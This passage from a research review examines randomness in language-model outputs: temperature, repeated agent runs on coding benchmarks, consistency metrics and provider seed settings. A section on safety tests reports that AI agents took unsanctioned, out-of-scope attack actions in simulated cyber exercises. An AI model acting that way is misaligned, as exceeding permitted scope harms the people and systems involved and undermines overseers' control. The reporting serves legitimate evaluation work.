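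The reverse happens when the correct answer has the highest logit. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the correct answer's logit is one higher than the other's on 60% of questions and one lower on the remaining 40%.

| T | Correct when the right answer leads | Correct when it trails | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 52% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 58% |
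| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Overall accuracy changes by only 5 points between T = 1 and greedy decoding, although the results on individual questions change completely. If the right answer were the most likely one on exactly half the questions, overall accuracy would be 50% at every temperature. If it were the most likely on fewer than half, lowering the temperature would make the model less accurate. Gains on some questions and losses on others may partly explain why Renze and Guven saw so little change in the averages.

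Greedy decoding can also hide variation that would warn a user that an answer may be wrong. Someone who asks about Turkey ten times at T = 1 will probably see both cities and may decide to check. At temperature zero, the same person sees "Istanbul" ten times and may take the agreement as evidence that the answer is right. A low temperature also doesn't make a model reply "I don't know" unless that was already the most probable reply. In the experiment by McCarty and Morales, people gave some form of "I don't know" 54 times, while the language models never did.

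### Loops and lost alternatives

A low temperature can also cause problems, the best known of which is repetition. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites a 2020 paper in which Holtzman and colleagues found that greedy decoding and beam search often produce repetitive text.

Lowering the temperature can make a model repeat itself for longer. Suppose a model has just finished a sentence and can either repeat it or move on. At T = 1, it repeats the sentence with probability 0.8 and moves on with probability 0.2, and these probabilities stay the same after every repeat. Moving on takes five tries on average. At T = 0.5, the odds of repeating rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and moving on takes 17 tries on average. At T = 0.2, the odds are 1,024:1, and the average is 1,025 tries. Under greedy decoding, the model repeats the sentence until it reaches the length limit.

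In a real model, further repetition can become more likely as repeated text fills the context. A model has more chances to enter such a loop during long reasoning than in a short reply, so the risk probably matters more for reasoning models.

The second problem appears when someone draws many answers to the same question. In the example about Turkey, nine answers at T = 1 have a 94% chance of including "Ankara". The chance is 6% at T = 0.2 and zero with greedy decoding, because greedy decoding gives the same answer all nine times, apart from any token flips. Hassan and colleagues likewise found that ten attempts call for a higher temperature than one.

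Extra answers help only if there is a good way to choose among them. A programmer can run nine versions of a program and keep one that passes the tests. A majority vote is less useful when the model favours the wrong answer. At T = 1, "Ankara" would win a vote among nine answers only about 7% of the time, worse than its 27% chance in a single draw. Voting helps when the model favours the right answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time on a single answer and 73% of the time with a vote among nine.

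The same paper measured how much voting improved on a greedy answer at different temperatures and numbers of samples. The models had to label the sentiment of short texts and say whether they were sarcastic. The largest gains came at temperatures of roughly 0.65 to 0.85 with 8 to 32 samples. For LLaMA-2 13B, the largest gains were about 15 points on sentiment and 18 on sarcasm. For the much stronger LLaMA-3 70B, they were 5 and 10, since its greedy answers were more often right already. The general pattern is plausible, but the exact range is unreliable because some of the paper's numbers contradict each other.

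### One setting, different models

The same temperature can produce different amounts of randomness in two models, because training affects how far apart their logits are. Suppose the top two tokens are one logit apart in the first model and two logits apart in the second, and all other tokens have negligible probability. At T = 0.5, the first model outputs the likelier token 88% of the time and the second 98%. The first would need a temperature of 0.25 to match the second.

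Lowering the temperature can affect some models much more than others. On HIC-Bench, going from 1.0 to 0.4 cut DeepSeek-V3's rate of defective hallucinations by 56% but Qwen2.5-14B's by only 9%.

Users of some reasoning models can't choose the temperature. When McCarty and Morales ran their first tests, the APIs for Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models fixed it at 1.0, while Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed the 0.1 they wanted. Yang and colleagues left DeepSeek-R1 out of their temperature comparison because it didn't support the setting. Neither paper gives the companies' reasons. One plausible reason is the risk of loops. Another is that developers often train reasoning models on sampled answers, so the models may work best near the temperature used in training.

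These restrictions can also distort comparisons between companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the imagery task, and McCarty and Morales wondered whether its low temperature was the reason, so they varied the temperature of Gemini 3 Pro. They found no difference, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the test used a newer model.

### Whether one fixed answer is desirable

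People also disagree about whether a model should give the same answer every time. Thinking Machines treats unwanted variation as a bug that engineers can fix, and the practical case for that view is strong. An engineer who changes a program built around a model needs to know whether the change caused a different reply. A scientist who publishes a result wants others to be able to reproduce it, and an investigator may need to recreate the exact answer that led to a bad decision.

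Repeatability also helps with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it has just sampled. The method assumes that the software generating the answers and the software training the model compute the same probabilities, but differences in rounding make those probabilities diverge.

*Stochastic CHAOS* accepts these uses but objects to making determinism the normal goal. It mainly argues that a model defines a distribution over answers, so a single answer hides both what the model can do and how it can fail. For ordinary use, it proposes aiming instead to keep the proportions of different answers stable, and to keep the meaning stable even if the wording varies.

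The paper's experiments use greedy decoding as the deterministic case, so they don't test repeatability itself, which is what engineers mean by determinism. Seeded sampling on batch-invariant software is also repeatable, and it would keep every benefit that the paper attributes to sampling.

The comparisons also give sampling more computation than greedy decoding. One experiment measured how much of their accuracy 17 models kept on four language-understanding tasks when the questions were reworded. GPT-4o kept 75% to 84% with greedy decoding, which used one answer per question, and 87% to 93% with sampling, which used a majority vote among ten answers. Much of the difference may come from the voting, which takes about ten times as much computation.

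The paper's maps of temperature and sample size support this suspicion. On the sentiment task, Mistral-7B gained about 10 points at its best setting, but the gain fell quickly towards zero with fewer than four samples. One sampled answer therefore seems to have done about as well as one greedy answer. It may have done worse, but the maps wouldn't show a loss because their colour scale starts at zero.

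In another experiment, models summarised news articles under instructions about length, content and style. With the sampling method, a model wrote eight summaries, which were scored on how well they followed the instructions and matched the article, and the best was kept. The final evaluation used the same scores, so picking the best of eight was almost certain to improve the results. LLaMA-3's success rate rose from 48% with one greedy summary to 64%, a surprisingly small gain. If eight sampled summaries each had an independent 48% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time. The failures must have been concentrated in certain articles and instructions, where more attempts made little difference.

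The paper also counts "collapsed failures", questions that the greedy answer gets wrong and at least one sampled answer gets right. It treats them as evidence that the model could solve the problem. But one of the three datasets, StrategyQA, consists of yes-or-no questions, and eight coin tosses would give the right answer at least once 99.6% of the time. The paper does require the reasoning to be consistent with the correct answer, though a model can write such reasoning for a lucky guess.

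Several of the reported numbers don't agree:

- The caption of a graph of accuracy against the number of samples still contains the word "Placeholder".
- The text says that LLaMA-3 8B went from about 55% to 75% on sentiment with 16 samples, while a later figure puts the gain at about 6 points.
- The summary experiment's table shows gains of 16 points for LLaMA-3 and 19 for Mixtral-8×22B, but the graph of the same results levels off at 10 to 13.

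These problems make the paper poor evidence for how much greedy decoding hides, but they don't affect its central point about testing. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to a certain request 2% of the time when it samples. A greedy test will produce that reply either every time or never, so it can't measure the 2% rate. If a product samples its answers, its developers need to test it with sampling too.

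Fixed answers also create a security risk. If an attacker finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, greedy decoding makes the attack work every time on the same software. This also helps defenders, who can reproduce the attack and check that their fix stops it.

The two sides therefore disagree less than the paper's title suggests. Repeatable arithmetic lets researchers investigate any particular answer, and running the model with many seeds lets them measure how often each kind of answer occurs. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether repeatability is worth running slower software. A casual user asking for dinner ideas, for example, gains little from getting the same list twice.

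### Older models and automated judges

Most of the evidence on temperature comes from models that companies have since replaced. HIC-Bench used GPT-4o and other models from the same period, and the trivia and drug-discovery experiments varied the temperature of models with about 8 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Pro is the only recent reasoning model in these tests, and it was tested on one task with 60 items. A newer model might be less sensitive to temperature if its logits are further apart, or more sensitive if it reasons for much longer before it answers.

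The answers were often very short. HIC-Bench cut off each reply at 70 tokens, which leaves little room for a loop to form or an early mistake to grow. Its results are weak evidence of how temperature affects an agent that writes tens of thousands of tokens and acts on them.

Automated grading adds another uncertainty. HIC-Bench used language models as judges and set their temperature to 0 to make the grading more precise. This makes a judge more consistent but not more accurate, because a biased judge will repeat its bias. If judges favour text that models are most likely to produce, they will also tend to favour answers written at low temperatures.

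The trivia experiment avoided model judges by counting a reply as correct if it contained an accepted answer, so a reply that named both Ankara and Istanbul as the capital of Turkey would pass. McCarty and Morales recruited 376 people to rate the answers and combined those ratings with their own. But the recruits gave high marks to answers that merely repeated the letters in the instructions, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d, even after the researchers had told them not to.

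## The same agent run many times

Most published scores for AI agents come from running the agent once on each task in a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the same coding agents repeatedly to find out how much such a score depends on luck.

They used the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified. In each task, the agent has to fix a reported problem in a real open-source program, and automated tests check whether it succeeded. They tested three open models: Qwen3-32B from Alibaba; DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with extra training on coding tasks; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two agent programs, which carry out the model's tool calls and return the results. The researchers wrote one of these programs, nano-agent, themselves, so no model could have been trained with it. The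 other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE's developers used it in training.

Each combination ran through the 500 tasks ten times at the temperature its developers recommend and ten times at temperature zero. The 120 passes produced 60,000 trajectories, averaging about 31 tool calls each. The table gives the mean share of tasks solved in a single pass, followed by the standard deviation across the ten passes.

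| Model and recommended temperature | Agent program | At recommended temperature | At zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, 0.2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
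| Devstral-2, 0.2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten identical passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, at its recommended temperature in R2E-Gym, Qwen3-32B solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst pass and 26.4% in its best, so someone who ran it only once could have reported either number.

### A later split and the same spread

At temperature zero, two runs on the same task stayed identical for longer. The median position of the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, and from token 9 to token 32 for Qwen3-32B.

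At temperature zero, the scores still spread as widely as before. The standard deviation was higher in four of the six rows and the same in the other two. But ten passes give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Pooled across the rows, it is about 1.2 points at the recommended temperatures and 1.5 at zero. Chance could easily produce a gap that size, so the data don't show that temperature zero widened the spread.

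Bjarnason and colleagues examined in detail two runs in which they asked Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, to change a part of the web framework Django called Paginator, which splits long lists into pages, so that Python's ordinary loops would work on it. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, the model wrote in one run that it would "search for" the Paginator class and in the other that it would "check" the Django source code. It then searched a single file in the first run, having assumed the file's location, and the whole folder in the second. The first run reached the right file but failed because the model inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. In the second run, the model looked at the surrounding code more carefully and solved the task.

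Rounding differences between batches could have caused the split, but the researchers didn't trace it. The case also doesn't prove that token 94 decided the outcome. The model kept making separate choices in each run after that, and the misplaced code came later. To find out how much the phrase mattered, someone would have to restart the task many times from each wording, as Bigelow and colleagues did with short answers.

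### Why the spread persists

The spread of the scores depends on how uncertain the agent's success is on each task. Suppose the agent solves a given task with probability p, independently of the other tasks. That task adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number solved, so over N tasks the standard deviation of the score is

SD = √( mean of p(1 − p) / N )

A task that the agent always solves, or never solves, adds nothing to the variance in the number of tasks solved. A task it solves half the time adds 0.25, the maximum. If 40% of the tasks were of the second kind and the rest of the first, the mean variance per task would be 0.1. With 500 tasks, the standard deviation of the score would then be √(0.1 / 500) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points, close to what Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

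The formula doesn't include the position where two runs first differ. When two runs diverge at token 56 of a job with dozens of tool calls, nearly all the work is still ahead, so the result is almost as uncertain as if they had diverged at token 5. Temperature zero would narrow the spread only if it pushed the chance of success on individual tasks towards 0 or 1.

### What temperature zero did to DeepSWE

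DeepSWE-preview solved far fewer tasks at temperature zero, although the spread stayed about the same. Its score fell by 11 points in nano-agent and by 15 in R2E-Gym. Devstral-2's score didn't change significantly in either program. Qwen3-32B's score stayed level in one and fell by 1.6 points in the other, which is weak evidence of a real drop among six comparisons.

The researchers changed only the temperature, so it caused the fall. The reason is less clear. Bjarnason and colleagues credit random exploration, which helps the model find solutions at the higher temperature. Alternatively, greedy decoding may trap the model in loops, or the extra training may suit the model only to a temperature near 1.

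A comparison with Qwen3-32B, the model from which DeepSWE was made, fits that last idea. In nano-agent, the extra training raised the score by 15 points at the recommended temperatures but by only 4 at temperature zero. In R2E-Gym at temperature zero, DeepSWE did slightly worse than Qwen3-32B. Someone who tested both models only at temperature zero to get a cleaner comparison would have concluded that the training achieved very little.

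The agent program mattered even more for Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. R2E-Gym stops after 100 tool calls and nano-agent after 500, but the programs differ in other ways, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of each difference.

### At least once and every time

A score of 34.4% could mean that an agent reliably solves about a third of the tasks, or that it has about a one-in-three chance of solving each task. Two measures distinguish these cases: pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed.

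If an agent runs a task m times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent solves a task in 4 of 10 runs, and k is 2. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten runs. Both runs fail in 15 of those pairs and both succeed in 6, so pass@2 is 30/45, or 67%, and pass^2 is 6/45, or 13%.

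The next table shows figures from Bjarnason and colleagues for two agents at their recommended temperatures. The last row, added for comparison, shows what DeepSWE's figures would be if it had the same 34.4% chance on every task.

| Agent | One run | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
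| DeepSWE with equally hard tasks | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |

The real agent is far from the last row because some tasks are much harder than others. Five runs of DeepSWE would all fail on 47% of the tasks, all succeed on 15.5%, and give mixed results on the remaining 37%. Devstral-2 is more consistent, but five runs would still give mixed results on 27% of tasks.

These figures also allow a check on the 1.4-point estimate. A beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, can describe how the chance of success varies from task to task. Fitted to Devstral-2's three figures, the curve predicts a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and the measured value was 1.1. A rougher fit to DeepSWE's figures predicts about 1.4, and the measured value was 1.5. Independent chance on each task is therefore enough to explain the spread.

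Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass@k and pass^k as optimistic and pessimistic bounds on an agent's performance. These bounds apply only for a chosen k, since increasing k raises pass@k and lowers pass^k. Pass@k is useful only when someone can recognise a success, for example with automated tests. A customer who asks an agent to change a flight gets one attempt, and a company that handles thousands of such requests cares more about pass^k.

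### Agents with fixed tools

Some differences between runs could come from outside the model, since a real tool can time out or return something new. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) removed this source of variation by using ten simulated tools, for things like email, calendars and stock lists, that always return the same output for the same input. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1.0, for a total of 1,140 runs.

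Because the tools were fixed, the model or the servers running it must have caused any difference between runs of the same task. Yagubyan scored how closely the runs' sequences of tool names matched, with 1 for identical sequences, and the average was 0.87. The details that the models passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, matched less well, at 0.69. Fewer than 5% of final replies had exactly the same wording.

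Part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 arises because the second score compares the two runs step by step. When they call different tools at the same step, the details count as a complete mismatch. One extra call near the start can therefore lower the score for every later step, even if the agent then does the same things in both runs.

Yagubyan also reports that 60% of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps, and suggests that companies could catch most of the variation by checking only those steps. But the tasks were short, averaging 1.9 tool calls for the easy ones and 3.0 for the hard ones, so the runs had few later steps in which to diverge. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence about where differences would first appear in an agent that makes dozens of calls.

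The agent behaved less consistently when requests were vague. For requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the details matched at 0.52, against 0.72 for clearly specified tasks. Vagueness may explain this, because a vague request can reasonably be carried out in more ways. But there were only four vague requests, and they were different tasks from the clearly specified ones. Comparing vague and precise versions of the same request would be a better test.

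The agents also succeeded more often where their tool sequences were more consistent. In the more consistent half of the combinations of model and task, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the other half. Yagubyan treats consistency as a signal of reliability that needs no answer key. But this is only a correlation, with a coefficient of 0.32. A hard task can make an agent both inconsistent and wrong. In that case, forcing it to repeat the same steps would make it wrong in the same way each time. The grading also strengthens the correlation, because a run counted as correct only if it used every required tool, so a run that left one out lowered both the consistency and correctness scores.

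### Straying from the usual path

Comparing a model's successful and failed runs on the same task controls for task difficulty. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) did this with public data from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks that involve real software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Each of 22 models had attempted each task three times.

Of the 2,286 model-task combinations with all three runs, 286 succeeded every time, 1,485 failed every time, and 515 had mixed results. Results for five of the models, all from 2025, show how much variation between runs a single score can hide.

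| Model | One run | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.5% | 57.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 36.4% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 35.2% | 54.6% | 16.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 18.9% | 33.0% | 5.7% |
| o3 | 18.6% | 26.8% | 10.3% |

Grok 4 Fast and o3 score nearly the same on a single run, but o3 solved almost twice as many tasks on all three attempts. Compared with Gemini, the DeepSeek model had more tasks that it solved at least once but fewer that it solved every time.

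Lee regards the 515 mixed cases as failures of reliability, because the model had shown it could do the task, and the 1,485 "always fail" cases as failures of ability. Three runs are too few to separate the two kinds of failure well. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task fails three times in a row 73% of the time, so some of the "always fail" cases would become mixed with more attempts.

To explain the mixed cases, Lee defined the usual path for each task as the set of tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs by models from other developers. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with that set, divided by the number of different tools in the two combined. In the mixed cases, adherence averaged 0.06 higher in successful runs than in failed runs of the same model on the same task. A call to a tool outside the usual set made a further such call about 23 percentage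 points more likely.

Lee calls this causal evidence because the model and task are the same and only chance separates the runs. Chance may well decide which runs succeed, but nobody assigned the runs to follow the usual path or leave it. Adherence depends on what the agent does during the run, so failure can cause low adherence as easily as low adherence can cause failure. An agent that has lost track of the task will try other tools, and one that gives up never reaches the last step.

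In Lee's own example, the usual tools for one task included one that writes a file and one that declares the task finished. The failed run never wrote the file, so its low adherence partly reflects its failure to finish the job.

The timing of the gap fits this interpretation too. Successful and failed runs had nearly equal adherence for the first half of the task, and the difference of 0.012 at the midpoint could be due to chance. Most of the gap opened in the last quarter. Adherence counts only the names of tools, so this timing doesn't establish Lee's conclusion that agents drift gradually and that early branching can't explain their failures. In the Django case, both runs began with the same command-line tool and would have had identical adherence at that point, although they were already searching different places.

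Lee also estimates that if software restarted the third of runs in the mixed cases that strayed furthest, the success rate of those runs would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. This estimate is untested, and it assumes that restarted runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do. But a plain restart is just another random attempt, and about 49% of all runs in the mixed cases succeeded, so the gain would probably be roughly half as large or less. In practice, nobody would know in advance which tasks were mixed cases. Lee acknowledges that some hidden factor could cause runs both to stay on the usual path and to succeed, and proposes an experiment that copies a run at the point where it strays and steers only one of the copies back.

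### Scoring consistency directly

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and four colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tried to turn consistency into a standard measurement. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent ran each task five times. The tasks were 165 research tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers excluded the other τ-bench airline tasks because others had found errors in them.

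The outcome consistency score is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and only 0.04 if three succeed. Outcome consistency was low for every model. Overall reliability, which also covers things such as handling faulty tools and estimating confidence, improved only a little over two years, while accuracy rose much faster.

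The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders. Yagubyan found more stable sequences, perhaps because a task with two or three calls allows few possible orders.

With only five runs, an agent that has an even chance of passing or failing each time gets an average consistency score of 0.2 instead of zero. An agent that fails every task gets a perfect 1, because consistent failure counts as consistency. Rabanser and colleagues note that small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so, and suggest that this is because large models have more ways to solve a task. It may also be because small models fail the same tasks every time. Comparing existing models can't settle which explanation is right, since they differ in training and much else besides size.

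Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero to remove variation from sampling, but they couldn't do this for the reasoning models, which ran at the provider's default. An agent that browses the web can also give different answers because a page has changed between runs. They also point out that an agent may be more accurate at a temperature other than zero, as DeepSWE's results show.

None of these studies controlled every source of variation. Yagubyan fixed the tools but let the models sample, while Bjarnason and colleagues and the Princeton group turned sampling off where they could but left other sources in place. An agent on batch-invariant software with fixed tools should repeat itself exactly, and adding the sources back one at a time would show how much each contributes to differences in success.

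### Frequencies in safety tests

Luck partly averages out over the 500 tasks of a coding benchmark, but a safety test may consist of one long exercise that the testers can repeat only a few times.

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It reports that Anthropic's model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. The model could therefore complete the exercise, but ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often it would, since the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 11% to 60%.

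The exact success rate of a single attempt matters less for an attacker who can keep trying. The relevant measure is then pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For ten fresh attempts, this is about 69% if the success rate is 11%, and about 97% if it is 30%.

The success rate matters more when people compare models. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). That is twice as many successes as the earlier version had, but if both versions had the same success rate of about 45%, two sets of ten attempts would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. Better evidence of improvement is that the newer version completed a second exercise, which no model had completed before, in 3 of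 10 attempts.

Counting the steps completed in each expensive run gives more information than recording only success or failure. The network exercise has 32 steps, and the April version of Mythos Preview completed 22 on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The 3 out of 10 result counts an attempt that stops at step 31 as a failure, just like one that stops at step 3, even though the model completed far more of the exercise in the first.

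Testers also count how often a model does something it shouldn't. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. More runs give a more precise estimate of how often a model does this. If a model did it in 30% of its runs, for example, the 95% interval would be about 22% to 40% with 100 runs, and 27% to 33% with 1,000.

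OpenAI's own tests seem to point the other way. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Both results can be true, because a frequency describes a model in a particular set of situations, and a model that behaves better in everyday coding can behave worse in a simulated cyber exercise. More runs of either test would make its own figure more precise but would not improve the estimate from the other.

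The measured rate also depends on what the testers count. After some agents overstepped the limits of a cyber test, AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The overall rate of 8% matches neither model's rate. Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs would give 16%, but that counts some runs more than once, and an agent that has already gone out of scope may be more likely to do so again.

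### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two teams each run their agent once on the 500 coding tasks, and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. Even if the agents are equally good, the second will score at least 2 points higher about one time in six. Developers often announce gains of 2 or 3 points for a new model or method.

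Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of runs each agent needs:

n = 2 · ((1.96 + 0.84) · σ / Δ)²

σ is the standard deviation of a single run, and Δ is the true difference between the agents. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If Δ is 2 points and σ is 1.5 points, n is 8.8, so each agent needs about 9 runs. The table shows the results for the smallest, middle and largest standard deviations in the data.

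| True difference | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. The formula also assumes that σ is known. A team that has to estimate σ from the same runs needs about ten runs, and can still expect to miss a real 2-point gain one time in five.

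Repeating the same tasks can't show whether a gain would carry over to different ones. If the 500 tasks are a sample of a wider kind of work, the choice of tasks adds an error of about 1.6 points to the score of an agent like DeepSWE, however many times it runs them. When two agents attempt the same tasks, some of this error cancels out of the comparison, because tasks that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

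Repeated runs are expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues spent about 3,500 GPU-hours on the two models they ran on their own machines, or roughly 44 for each pass through the 500 tasks. At that rate, comparing two agents takes 88 GPU-hours with one run each and nearly 800 with nine. They accept that this is hard on university groups, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the end. Larger models and longer tasks add to the expense. The Decoder, reporting on a study by AISI, writes that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Even a large company may be unable to afford nine runs of a task that takes a person a week. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* treats testing as a limit on research in its own right.

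One way to save money is to use fewer tasks. Hugging Face cites work on HELM, a broad test of language models, in which researchers cut the computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. That works when the models' scores are far apart. With 100 coding tasks instead of 500, the standard deviation from chance alone would rise from 1.4 to 3.2 points. Detecting a 2-point gain would then take five times as many runs, so the total number of attempts would be the same, about 4,500 per agent. If a team can afford that many attempts and has more tasks available, it does better to try new tasks than to repeat old ones, because new tasks also reduce the error from the choice of tasks.

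Another way is to stop early where the answer is already clear. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues propose checking the results as they come in and ending the test once they are sufficient for the decision at hand. This requires stricter stopping rules than an ordinary significance test, because someone who keeps checking will eventually see a lucky streak. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch applies the idea to individual tasks and keeps repeating only those whose success rate is still uncertain. The paper reports that this saved 57% to 97% of the trials in a test with 200 items and ten planned repeats. AISI's *Optimal stopping* offers the method as free software.

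The savings are likely to be smaller where they would help most, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row may still succeed one time in ten. In a safety test, that rare success could be the result that matters. Pilditch's method is therefore deliberately more cautious with weak models.

Detecting a large difference doesn't require repeated runs. DeepSWE's score in nano-agent fell from 31.4% at one temperature to 20.4% at another, a drop nearly eight times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs. One run at each temperature would almost certainly have revealed it.

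## What varies in services people use

Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can fix the batch, the seed and the tools. In a commercial service, the provider controls nearly everything between the user's request and the reply. Evidence about live services therefore comes from repeated requests, what providers publish, and occasionally an operator's own records.

### One prompt, one seed, 1,000 replies

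In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. For each distinct opening of any length, including those found in only one reply, they counted the different tokens that came next. About 95% of the openings led to a single next token, about 5% to two, and 0.2% to more than two.

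So the replies diverged despite the fixed seed, but only at a small minority of points. The 5% is the share of points where replies forked, not the share of replies that differed. Suppose 1,000 replies of 100 tokens have the same first 50 tokens and then split into two groups of identical replies. The tree has 150 points and one fork, whether the second group contains 500 replies or only one. Points that only one reply reaches can't fork, which lowers the percentage. The paper doesn't report how many of its 1,000 replies differed, so its figures can't be converted into a rate of token flips.

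It doesn't report the temperature either. At temperatures above zero, two replies can diverge because rounding moved the boundary between two tokens' probability ranges, or because the service didn't apply the seed exactly.

When Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test on their own machine, using vLLM and the open model Llama-3.1-8B, only 0.2% of the points forked. They attribute the difference to the steadier load and arithmetic of a local machine. That is plausible because batching affects rounding, but the local test also used a different model, and some models have more near ties than others. The published figures for GPT-4o mini also come from a single prompt.

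### What providers promise about seeds

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all say they try to make answers repeatable. In its API reference page *Create chat completion*, OpenAI promises a "best effort to sample deterministically" when a developer sets a seed, but doesn't guarantee the result. Google makes a similar promise in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* and tells developers to expect a small amount of variation at temperature zero.

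Microsoft warns customers that raising the limit on reply length generally makes replies less repeatable, even when a seed is set. But raising the limit should not affect a reply that would have ended before reaching the lower limit.

A seed can't help if the provider changes its servers between two requests. To address this, OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced the seed alongside the system fingerprint, a code returned with each reply. According to OpenAI, the code identified the combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings behind a reply, and updates to the servers' numerical settings might change it a few times a year. If the seed, the request and the fingerprint all matched, the replies would "mostly be identical". The fingerprint probably didn't reflect how busy the servers were, so two requests with the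 same code could still be processed in batches of different sizes.

OpenAI now marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, meaning it discourages their use and may withdraw them. Its guide *Advanced usage* still explains how to combine them. For new projects, the company recommends its newer interface, Responses. A developer complains in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that Responses has no seed setting. Another contributor suggests setting top-p to one millionth, which leaves only the most probable token. This removes the random draw but doesn't prevent token flips. Without a fingerprint, developers also lose one of the few direct signs that something behind the interface has changed.

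### A documentation assistant run ten times

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), who work at Adobe, studied an assistant already in service that answers questions about software products. The assistant decides what to search for in the documentation, how many searches to run at once and when to stop, then writes an answer. The researchers asked it 739 questions ten times each, keeping the model, tools, documents and decoding settings fixed. They had much better access than an ordinary customer and could read the record of every step.

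Each question had one known documentation page that contained the answer. The assistant found that page in 61.5% of all runs. It found the page in all ten runs for 50.9% of questions and in none for 30.6%. The outcome varied between runs for only the other 18.5%, but a user asking one of those questions couldn't tell from a single answer that another attempt might go differently.

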